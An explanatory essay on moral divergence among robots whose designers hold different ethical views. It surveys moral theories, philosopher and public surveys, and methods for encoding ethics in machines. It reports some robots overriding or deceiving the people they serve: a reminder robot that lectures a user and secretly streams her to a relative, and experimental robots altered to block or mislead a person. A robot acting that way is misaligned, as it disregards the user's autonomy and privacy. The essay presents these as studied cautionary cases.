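# Whose moral values robots follow when their designers disagree

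## The problem and the background it needs

Machine ethics studies how to make machines whose own behaviour meets moral standards, while computer ethics deals with what people do with their machines. Moral philosophers disagree about right and wrong, so designers who each follow a defensible view can build robots that treat the same situation differently. This is called moral divergence. The problem grows with the number of companies making robots, and some writers fear that enough divergence would bring disorder. "Designer" here means the person, team or company whose choices determine how a robot behaves, including whoever trained the AI model inside it.

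Suppose an eighty-year-old woman lives in a block of flats for older people and takes blood pressure tablets. One company made the reminder robot in her flat, and another made the care robot in the shared lounge downstairs. She decides to skip a dose. The robot in her flat asks to see the empty pillbox, lectures her on the importance of taking her medicine and streams the exchange to her daughter. The robot in the lounge reminds her once, accepts her refusal and tells nobody. Both robots are working as designed. The first company thought her health mattered more than her irritation, and the second thought a competent adult may refuse a tablet in private.

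Anderson and Anderson described the first of these robots in *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection that helped to establish the field. It was a small mobile robot, then in production, that did little more than set and give reminders. In a demonstration video, the robot asks its user to show her empty pillbox and then lectures her, while a relative watches over the internet. Nothing in the video suggests that she knows the relative is watching. The Andersons thought the lecture was paternalistic and the watching probably breached her privacy. They added that designers do not always notice that a machine's behaviour has a moral side.

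### Three families of moral theory

Two companies might differ in this way through carelessness, or because they sell to different customers. The problem is harder when each has thought about the matter and follows a view that serious philosophers defend. Most such views belong to one of three families.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone affected. A utilitarian designer would estimate how much the lecture and the video link help the woman's health, weigh that against her annoyance and lost privacy, and choose the option with the better total.

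Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when other choices would bring better outcomes. If the woman has a right to refuse her tablet, an improvement in her blood pressure does not entitle a machine to keep pressing her until she gives in. Promises also create duties. The robot in the Andersons' video promises to tell its user when her favourite programme starts, and they doubted that it could cope if keeping a promise conflicted with a more important duty.

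Virtue ethics is the view that right action is what a person of good character would do. A designer who follows it would ask how a patient and honest carer would handle a skipped dose. Such a carer might urge the person to take the dose one day and let it go another day, so this view is harder than the others to write as a rule.

Professional philosophers divided almost evenly among the three theories in a 2020 survey, as Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki note in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023). A theory alone does not settle what a robot will do. A consequentialist who believed that lectures make patients stubborn would build a robot very like the quiet one in the lounge.

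### Four kinds of ethical machine

Machines also differ in how much moral reasoning they contain. The usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor, who set it out for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have moral consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is an ethical impact agent if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for exploited child jockeys.

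An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or of an aircraft on a collision path, and cash machines that check a customer's balance and limit daily withdrawals. When these machines do the right thing, it is because an engineer arranged it in advance, and they have no principles to apply to new cases.

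An explicit ethical agent can identify and process moral information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Three laws imprinted in their brains require them, in order of priority, to avoid harming people or letting people come to harm, to obey orders, and to preserve themselves. Moor did not think the laws would work, because a robot that took the first one seriously might roam the world preventing accidents, or veto any of its owner's plans that involved risk. The last kind is the full ethical agent, which makes moral judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

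An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. This is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answered several papers that had argued against developing such machines, and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue responsibly. That dispute matters less to moral divergence than one might expect, because two fixed routines can differ as sharply as two reasoning machines. A reminder robot with a fixed routine is only an implicit ethical agent, so a ban on artificial moral agents would not change the situation of the woman in the flats.

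The boundary between implicit and explicit is also less clear than the classification suggests. Anderson and Anderson record the objection that a neural network that learns how to behave from examples falls somewhere between the two, since nobody wrote down its principles, yet it handles cases nobody listed. This was a minor point in the theory in 2011, but it now applies to much of robotics because trained models increasingly control robots.

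### The argument in steps

The worry about disorder is a chain of seven claims:

1. Robots that work among people need moral choices built into them.
2. Designers make those choices.
3. Designers disagree about morality, because moral philosophy does.
4. Nothing forces the designers to converge.
5. Their robots share the same spaces.
6. So the robots behave inconsistently, treating like situations in unlike ways.
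7. So social order suffers.

The first five claims describe how things are now, and evidence can confirm or refute them. The sixth is an inference from the others, and one could test it by putting two robots in the same situation. The seventh is a prediction.

The first two claims are the most secure. Somebody decides whether a reminder robot asks to see the pillbox, and even if a company never considers the question, its robot will either ask or not. If the robot learns how to behave from data, people still shape the outcome, because they choose the data and the learning method.

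The claim about disagreement covers both moral philosophers and designers. Moral philosophers plainly disagree, but it does not follow that designers do, because few engineers take their views from moral philosophy, and people who disagree about theories often agree about cases. Anderson and Anderson emphasised that ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour in many particular dilemmas, even though all-encompassing principles may be elusive. They hoped that these dilemmas would include the ones autonomous machines will meet. Where ethicists do disagree, they thought it unwise to build machines that function autonomously. If every company took that advice, the argument would fail at its third step.

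The advice to stay out of moral controversy is hard to follow, because a company has to see the controversy coming, and the Andersons' own example suggests that companies often cannot. The makers of the reminder robot were building a device to help people remember their pills, and they probably did not realize that it raised an old dispute about when one may override a person for her own good.

Writers who claim that nothing forces convergence usually cite *Moral Machines*, a book by the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes their remark that people have different moral standards, and that there is no reason why all computational systems must conform to the same code of behaviour. The remark is weaker than the claim it supports, because Wallach and Allen deny only that machines *must* share one code. Laws, insurers,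 or a single supplier whose model ends up inside many companies' robots could still push machines towards one, so the fourth claim may be true now and false in ten years.

Participants in a roundtable on driverless vehicles and smart homes, recorded in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009), asked how anyone could regulate autonomous vehicles made by different manufacturers and owned by individuals. They had seen a smaller version of the problem on the railways, where automation is easiest on a metro with one operator and gets harder when several companies share the track. *Designed to Cooperate* (2021) extends the point to urban robots and drones, which will have separate owners with their own interests and will compete for parking spaces, kerbs and walkways. The paper treats a robot that will not cooperate in such places as unethical, whatever else it does well.

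Some kinds of robot have spread much further than others. Predictions about their spread have a poor record. In the mid-2000s South Korea enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010, and did not manage it. Robot vacuum cleaners have since sold in the tens of millions, but they seldom face a significant moral choice. Delivery robots are a better test because they move among strangers. By the start of 2026 Starship Technologies and Serve Robotics each had well over a thousand of them in service on pavements and campuses. Chinese manufacturers such as AgiBot and Unitree shipped thousands of humanoid robots during 2025, many of them to laboratories and businesses. Home humanoids have only just gone on sale. 1X began taking orders for its NEO in October 2025, at about 20,000 dollars, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Robots of different makes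 therefore already meet on some pavements, but few homes have two humanoids from rival companies.

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) uses a thought experiment to show how robots programmed with different moral theories can respond inconsistently to the same request. An obese customer who is eating for comfort asks a food-serving robot for another batch of rum-and-raisin chocolate muffins. A robot programmed with ethical egoism, which here prioritises the owner's own good, serves the muffins because they will satisfy the owner for a while. A utilitarian robot refuses because society would bear the cost of the extra health care.

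The same paper also complains that a machine that reasons from a single theory ends up opposing everybody who holds another view. This complaint is easy to confuse with the first, but it would hold even if there were only one robot in the world, or if every robot were identical. People who find the utilitarian robot insufferable would be no happier if all the others refused muffins too. Inconsistency between robots is therefore a separate problem from bad values in a robot, and fixing the first could make the second worse by giving everyone a robot with the same bad values.

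The final step of the argument, from inconsistent robots to damaged social order, is the most important and the least supported. "Social order" could mean that people can't predict what a robot will do, that robots obstruct each other, or that the public stops trusting any of them. Robots have already caused trouble in the street, but a blocked pavement need not have anything to do with moral theory. People with clashing moral views also share the pavement every day, mostly without incident, so anyone who predicts disorder has to explain why robots would be worse at this. One possible reason is that a single design decision can govern thousands of robots, while a person's moral quirks guide only that person.

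### Where the argument comes from

The oldest piece is *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), by the science writer Mitchell Waldrop. It begins with the young Asimov, who was tired of stories in which robots turn on their creators and imagined machines with engineered safeguards instead. Waldrop observed that intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers consciously intend it. He called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics", the phrase that gave the field its name. He thought a program might carry ethical concepts in a hierarchy of goals, and that the hard part would be stating those concepts precisely. His observation that machines embody values supplies the first two steps of the argument, but it applies to any machine and does not address rival makers.

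The Andersons' introduction to *Machine Ethics* quotes a warning that ethical issues should not be left for programmers to decide, "either implicitly or explicitly". The warning comes from the Royal Academy of Engineering, whose roundtable participants were thinking about smart homes. They feared that programmers' assumptions about elderly or confused users would be fixed in the software before anyone had asked those users what they wanted. They were not considering conflicts between one programmer's assumptions and another's.

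A 2017 paper by Kyle Bogosian made disagreement itself the central issue and proposed building machines that are uncertain about morality. Takeshita and colleagues draw two problems from it. First, moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and can lead to ideological conflict. Second, because so many theories compete, a machine built on any one of them is probably built on a mistaken one. If three theories are equally likely to be true, a designer who picks one has a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

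The first problem is a disagreement between people that could start before any robot leaves the factory, and the second would arise even if one person were building the only robot. Neither involves disorder among robots. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue that carried the paper, also present it as a response to uncertainty over which theory is correct, and do not mention a threat to social order. The seven-step argument is therefore better treated as a common worry than as Bogosian's thesis.

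Boddington and colleagues also questioned an apparent assumption of Bogosian's approach, that one moral theory is correct and each candidate has some probability of being it, much like rival hypotheses in science. Many moral theorists would reject that picture. If they are right, the editors suggested, a procedure for choosing between theories may belong more to politics than to ethics, because its real task is to adjudicate between the people who hold them.

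## How far moral philosophers and the public disagree

Two people who argue about the reminder robot could disagree at any of three levels. They might disagree about the particular case. One might think the robot should tell the woman's daughter about the missed dose, while the other thinks it should keep quiet. They might agree that it should keep quiet but hold different moral theories, with one appealing to the woman's right to privacy and the other to how unhappy being watched would make her. Or they might disagree about the nature of morality. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Error theorists are anti-realists who think that people who make ordinary moral claims are trying to state facts of this kind and always fail, because there are none.

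Only disagreement about cases leads directly to robots that behave differently. Two designers with opposed moral theories may build the same robot, and so may a moral realist and an error theorist. Disagreements about theories and the nature of morality matter mainly because they make disputes about cases harder to settle.

### What professional philosophers believe

The best evidence about philosophers comes from the two PhilPapers surveys, which Bourget and Chalmers describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). In 2009 they surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments in Australasia, Europe and North America. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. The table gives the most relevant 2020 results.

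| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63%, don't switch 13%, other 23% |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56%, push 22%, other 22% |
| Nature of morality | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26%, other 12% |

The shares for moral theories add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one. Of those who answered, 25% endorsed virtue ethics alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 20% deontology alone. The remaining third combined theories or gave another answer.

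The trolley problem and the footbridge are standard test cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers agree more about these cases than about theories. Of those who took a side, 83% would switch the trolley and 72% would refuse to push the man. Large majorities also agreed on some political questions, with 82% considering first-trimester abortion permissible and 75% considering capital punishment impermissible.

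This partly supports Anderson and Anderson's view that ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas, but they disagree about others. About 48% of respondents thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. That question would arise every evening for a household robot that cooks. Even a large majority would leave some disagreement. If robot makers held the same views as philosophers, about one in six of those with a definite opinion would build a machine that would not divert the trolley.

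The survey also shows that respondents' judgements about cases do not always match the moral theories they favour. Consequentialism seems to favour pushing the man, since five deaths are worse than one. But 532 respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and only 382 would push, so at least 150 of the 532 did not say they would push.

Philosophers' views had changed little since 2009. The raw figures from the two surveys are not comparable, so Bourget and Chalmers measured change only across similar departments. The ten largest shifts did not include support for any of the three theories, for realism or for anti-realism, but they did include support for refusing to switch the trolley, which rose by about three points. Philosophers who answered both surveys mostly kept their views, so a designer who waits for the profession to agree will probably wait a long time.

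These results probably understate how much the world's philosophers disagree. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition. Bourget and Chalmers also included no questions from non-Western traditions.

### Choosing a theory leaves most of the work

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out in *Which consequentialism?* that even if every robot maker adopted consequentialism, the makers would still have to settle many "free variables". Consequentialists fill in these parts of the theory differently because their intuitions conflict. The main ones are what counts as welfare, whose welfare counts, over what period, and how to add it up.

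Hedonists think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference utilitarians think it consists of getting what one wants, but they disagree about whether a preference must really be satisfied or whether the experience of satisfaction is enough, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. Suppose the woman with the reminder robot wants privacy but never learns that her daughter is watching through the video link. Her experience is no worse, so a hedonist designer would see no harm in the camera, while a designer who cares about real satisfaction would. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports strong intuitions on both sides and explores a hybrid view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13% of respondents favoured hedonism, 19% favoured desire satisfaction, and 53% favoured an objective list, the view that certain things are good for people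 whether or not they enjoy or want them.

Then the designer has to decide whose interests count. The standard utilitarian answer is that everyone's count equally. *Types of Utilitarianism*, an introductory guide, describes this as equal concern regardless of nationality, species or when someone lives, and notes that some philosophers allow or even require partiality towards friends and family. A similar question arises on a smaller scale with a care robot. The video link may let the daughter sleep at night, and if her relief counts as much as her mother's irritation, the case for the camera is stronger.

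Time raises a further question, because the lecture annoys the woman today and the stroke it might prevent is years away. In a formal model of moral reasoning, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write the value of a course of action as a sum over time:

M = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

Here U is total welfare at each step, and γ, the discount factor, can be any number between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly later welfare loses weight. If each step is a year and γ is 0.99, a stroke in ten years counts about 90% as much as one today. If γ is 0.9, it counts about 35% as much. Two designers who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions about the lecture because they chose different values of γ.

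The last variable is how to combine the welfare of different people. Suppose a care robot can divide its time among three residents in two ways. One gives them welfare levels of 9, 9 and 1, and the other gives each of them 6. A designer who adds up welfare prefers the unequal plan, by 19 to 18. A prioritarian gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. If they do this by adding the square roots of the welfare levels, for example, they prefer the equal plan, by about 7.3 to 7. Some consequentialists maximise average welfare instead of the total, but this matters only when the choice affects how many people there are, which a care robot's choices rarely do.

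*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that any formula that turns many people's welfare into one number will give the same score to some very different distributions. The paper concludes that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that the choice is "inherently contested and political". The same problem arises when people try to write consequentialism down. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a set of consequentialist principles arranged in articles, like a legal code. The article on aggregation accepts total welfare, average welfare, priority for the worse off and egalitarian measures. Other articles allow different views on which beings count and whether one must do the most good or only enough. A company that followed the code faithfully would still have to make most of the important decisions itself.

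Deontologists disagree among themselves too. Kant gave several formulas for the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of duty, and Kantians still dispute how the formulas relate and which should come first. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing ways of programming ethics fail because they make moral requirements too rigid, too flexible or too unpredictable. Disagreements within each theory mean there are many more than three possible moral designs, although Shulman and colleagues acknowledge that different versions of consequentialism often seem to recommend similar acts.

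### What the public wants from a self-driving car

Most people who meet a robot will have no moral theory in mind, but they may have firm views about how it should behave. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected such views through a website. Each visitor saw 13 scenes in which an autonomous car could not avoid killing someone, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The scenes varied nine factors. Five were traits of the potential victims: species (human or pet), age, sex, fitness and social status. The other four were the number of lives at stake, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

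For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the scenes' other features. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so people spared the young in roughly three out of four choices. Some of the remaining choices may reflect other features of the scene, but many people could still reject the preference for the young.

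The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the East than elsewhere and strongest in the South. Respondents in the South also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for women and for fit people. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

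Most of these are differences of degree, such as a weaker preference for sparing the young. When Awad and colleagues divided respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, they found no pair of groups with opposite preferences. Differences of degree can still produce different decisions when factors conflict. If a child runs into the road illegally and a car can avoid the child only by hitting two pensioners on a crossing, a car tuned to Southern preferences might save the child, while one tuned to Eastern preferences might save the pensioners.

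The public also disagrees with some official bodies. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who follow that rule should expect a strong backlash the first time an autonomous car sacrifices children.

That warning depends on whether the website measured what people want. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that it did not, because visitors had to choose one victim over another and could not choose equal treatment. They tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. When a second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% preferred equal treatment of children and the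 elderly. In a separate study, 89.9% of people preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that took them into account.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality more attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the third could just as accurately have described a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and the elderly. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a follow-up, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, although large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had stated their preferences using sliders, with equality at the midpoint. These data still showed preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing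 legally, but not for high-status people. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality.

Bigman and Gray therefore seem to be right about gender, fitness and status, but the dispute about age is unresolved. The slider answers are not decisive, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answer. The exchange matters for robots because some disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. People who would save different victims when forced to choose may be content with a car that ignores the victims' traits.

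The sample was also unrepresentative. Inside Science noted that the participants were volunteers who could afford internet access, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* reported that large parts of Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East had no participants. Awad and colleagues accepted that their sample was self-selected, but found that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more like American ones, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. The clusters are probably real, but the exact figures for any country describe only the people who visited the website.

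### Trained judgement is unsteady too

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether moral philosophers are less sensitive than other people to the way a question is put. They changed the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios, and philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a version of the switch case and a case in which someone kills one person to stop the runaway vehicle, either by pushing him or by dropping him through a trapdoor. When the switch case came first, 24% of respondents rated it morally the same as pushing. When it came second, 45%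 did. Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. The share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect.

Wording also affected how participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options gave the number of people who would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved.

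The evidence for order effects is weaker for general principles than for particular cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, under which killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, but that result did not replicate. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later research confirmed the effect on particular cases. Robot makers therefore can't rely on expert advice to produce agreement, because two companies could send the same dilemmas to the same ethicists in a different order and receive different answers.

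### What disagreement proves about moral facts

Some philosophers think moral disagreement is evidence that there are no moral facts. The classic version of this argument comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie observed that moral codes vary widely between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society. He thought this was better explained by people absorbing the values of the way of life they grow up in than by most people perceiving objective moral facts badly. People approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, he argued, and not the other way round. If so, one can explain people's moral beliefs without supposing that there are any moral facts.

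Mackie knew that scientists also disagree, and he did not conclude from this that there are no scientific facts. He thought scientific disputes arise because people speculate from inadequate evidence, and he doubted that moral disputes do. His argument from moral disagreement is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well rival explanations account for that disagreement.

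Realists reply that much moral disagreement arises between people who share the same principles but face different circumstances or hold different beliefs about the facts. David Brink made this argument against Mackie in 1984. The Moral Machine results on jaywalking fit both accounts. Mackie could say that people in countries with strong legal institutions have absorbed a respect for rules. A realist could say that everyone thinks it worse to break a rule that others follow, and that in some countries few people follow the rule against jaywalking. Mackie anticipated the realist reply and thought it explained only part of moral disagreement, because people often react to a case directly instead of applying a principle to it.

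Realists can also put some disagreement down to mistakes, since people reason badly and favour their own interests. Kanwal and colleagues, who were not writing about Mackie, describe how people who share the same values may still disagree because nobody has the time or capacity to consider everyone affected and follow every consequence. One person considers many people briefly, while another considers a few carefully. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give the realist some support, since a judgement that depends on the order of the questions looks like a mistake. But the sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should think the best-trained judges are detecting moral facts if they are this easy to sway.

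Another reply is that philosophers also disagree about moral realism, so if disagreement showed that a subject had no facts, there would be no fact about whether Mackie was right. This reply works against anyone who argues from disagreement alone, but it is less effective against Mackie, whose argument depends on what best explains the disagreement.

Disagreement is therefore some evidence against realism, but it is far from refuting it. Most philosophers seem unpersuaded by the sceptical conclusion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 5% of those who answered a more detailed question accepted or leaned towards error theory.

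### Why designers have a problem either way

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two problems that moral disagreement raises. The first is a sceptical problem that robot makers can leave to philosophers. Disagreement may give people reason to doubt that there are moral facts, or to be less confident in their own moral beliefs. The second, which robot makers cannot leave to philosophers, is the methodological problem of how to design a machine when neither the designers nor the people it affects can agree about what is right.

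Solving the sceptical problem would not solve the methodological one. Even if realism is true and there is a correct answer to whether the reminder robot should tell the daughter, the two companies still disagree about what it is. They could settle a disagreement about whether a cinema was open, one of Robinson's examples, by going to look, but they have no comparable way to check a moral theory. Each company can only build in the theory it *believes* to be true, and if their theories conflict, at least one of them will be wrong. Robinson assumes throughout the paper that there are moral truths, and the design problem still arises.

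Discovering that error theory is true would not help either. The robot would still either tell the daughter or not, and the people affected would still object to one choice or the other. But the kind of solution that makes sense might change, since looking for the correct answer is pointless if there isn't one. Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution, and people can disagree about which to use. She warns that, in the worst case, moral disagreement goes so deep that people cannot even agree on how to make decisions despite it.

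## How a designer's moral view gets into a robot

A company's engineers have to turn its view about the skipped tablet into something a machine can run. They can write rules, set numbers in a planner, have a program learn a principle from experts' verdicts on cases, or instruct an AI model in ordinary language. They can also make moral choices without noticing. Many robots combine several of these methods, and personal judgement enters each at a different point.

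### Written rules

The oldest method is to write rules for what the robot may do in a form that a computer can check. Other software proposes an action, and a checking program compares it with the rules and allows or blocks it. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes a well-known example, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor checks each proposed action against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It then uses a table to look up how much collateral damage is acceptable given the target's military importance. Arkin tested the design in simulation.

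Whoever fills in the table makes a moral judgement about how much harm to bystanders a target is worth. Programmers also make moral judgements when they translate vague words into code. The rules of engagement in Kosovo allowed minimum force against a person who was about to endanger life, if nothing else would prevent it. Matthias, a critic of Arkin's design, objected that applying this rule takes considerable interpretation and some knowledge of what people intend. A programmer would have to replace "about to" with something that sensors can detect, such as a raised weapon, and that choice would affect whom the robot shoots.

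Sharkey finds the same difficulty in Asimov's laws. A robot cannot avoid harm unless it can recognise harm, including emotional distress and injuries that appear much later. Rules for the reminder robot are easier to write. "If she refuses, stop" and "if she misses a dose, tell her daughter" are both short, and anyone who reads the program can see which one the company chose.

The rules can also come from outside the company. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that represents legal rules as symbols and uses them to limit a robot's plans. In its experiments, robots adapted when a sign changed colour and when someone added rules while the robots were running. With such a system, a legislature would make part of the moral judgement, but an engineer would still have to translate the statute into symbols.

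Manufacturers sometimes help write these outside rules. In December 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for humanoid robots, which Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. The draft requires robots to identify themselves as machines, get explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. A company that makes care robots would still have to decide whether helping a resident out of the bath counts as intimate contact and, if so, whether she must confirm it every morning.

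### Numbers in a planner

A planner is software that chooses a robot's actions. It predicts what each possible action would lead to, scores each prediction and picks the action with the best score. The designer decides what counts toward the score and how much.

Sharkey describes a robot of this type that Winfield and colleagues built for experiments. It had to reach a goal near a "hole" in the floor while other robots, standing in for people, wandered towards the hole. The robot simulated the results of its possible movements and ranked them by preferences the programmers had set. It could block another robot's path to save it. When two of the stand-ins headed for the hole at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them, because the programmers had given it no rule for which to save first. They could have fixed this by adding a preference for the nearest person, or the youngest, but they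 would then have been making a moral choice.

Vanderelst and Winfield later showed that small changes can make such a machine behave badly. Their robot watched a stand-in for a person choose between two shells, one of them correct. The first version warned the stand-in about a wrong choice. A competitive version got to the correct shell first and blocked the way, and an aggressive version sent the stand-in to the wrong shell.

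The numbers can matter just as much when nobody intends any harm. Suppose a reminder robot has to choose between telling the woman's daughter about a missed dose and keeping quiet, and picks the option with the lower cost:

cost = (H × harm to health) + (P × loss of privacy)

The designers choose the weights H, for harm to her health, and P, for loss of privacy. They estimate the harm to her health at 4 if the robot keeps quiet and 1 if it tells, and the loss of privacy at 0 if it keeps quiet and 5 if it tells. The total weighted harm is then 4H for keeping quiet and H + 5P for telling, so telling does less weighted harm whenever H is more than about 1.67 times P. A company's robot will inform the daughter if the company sets H at twice P, but not if it sets H at one and a half times P.

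Besides choosing the weights, someone had to make the moral judgement that being reported to one's daughter is a loss of 5, which no instrument can check. Doubling that figure has the same effect as doubling P, so an engineer who thinks of the estimates as purely technical could change the robot's morals by revising them. The formula also leaves out the daughter's peace of mind. Shulman and colleagues identified whose welfare counts as one of the free variables in consequentialism, and in a planner the welfare of anyone the designer leaves out has no weight.

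### Principles learned from experts' verdicts

Anderson and Anderson wanted a robot that could handle cases its programmers had not foreseen, without those programmers having to invent the principle it followed. Their method, described in *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American, starts from prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Their medication robot has three: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it might cause, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding the patient too often, or reporting her too soon, violates the third duty.

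The Andersons gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had already judged one decision to be ethically correct. The program produced a general principle that fitted those verdicts: a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously violate the duty to promote her welfare.

The Andersons then programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking the dose and how long it would take to lose that benefit. Nao uses these figures to calculate how well each option satisfies the three duties, and the results change as the hours pass. It reminds the patient once the principle ranks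 reminding above waiting. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

This robot would probably intrude less on the woman in the flats than the one that lectures her, but its behaviour would depend heavily on her doctor. If her doctor thinks one missed blood pressure tablet does almost no harm, the robot would let the matter go, but it would email a more anxious doctor.

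The Andersons' own judgement enters earlier, when they choose the duties and the cases. None of their three duties concerns privacy as such, so a report to the overseer counts against the robot only as a breach of autonomy. The cases matter too, as the Andersons' earlier program MedEthEx shows. Sharkey explains that it learned when a health worker should challenge a patient who refuses treatment. Its principle called for a challenge only if both the refusal was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a serious loss of benefit. Nao's principle has no such condition, so the robot can challenge a competent woman who has made a free choice. The two programs were for different tasks, and the Andersons may have been right to treat them differently, but a company that used Nao's principle where MedEthEx's was needed would get a robot that challenges patients much more readily.

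Designers of a program that learns from moral verdicts must also choose whose verdicts it learns from. The Andersons mention a 2005 proposal by Rzepka and Araki to search the web for what people have considered acceptable and answer new questions statistically. The program would then learn from whoever writes online instead of from experts. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even philosophers judge cases differently when the order of the cases changes. A program that learned from their verdicts could adopt a permanent principle that results from the order in which they happened to see the cases.

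### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a set of behaviour rules, written in ordinary language, for the AI model that controls a robot. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) explains that this has become possible because a language model can understand a rule against harming people even though "harm" is poorly defined. Traditional programs could not follow such a rule. This partly answers Sharkey's objection to Asimov's laws, but the word is still vague, and the model now interprets it in each situation instead of a programmer defining it in advance.

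An early example is AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from January 2024 that used language models to choose tasks for robots. Its constitution, which OODA Loop describes as a set of "safety-focused prompts", included instructions to avoid tasks involving humans or animals. People wrote these rules by hand and could not foresee every unusual danger.

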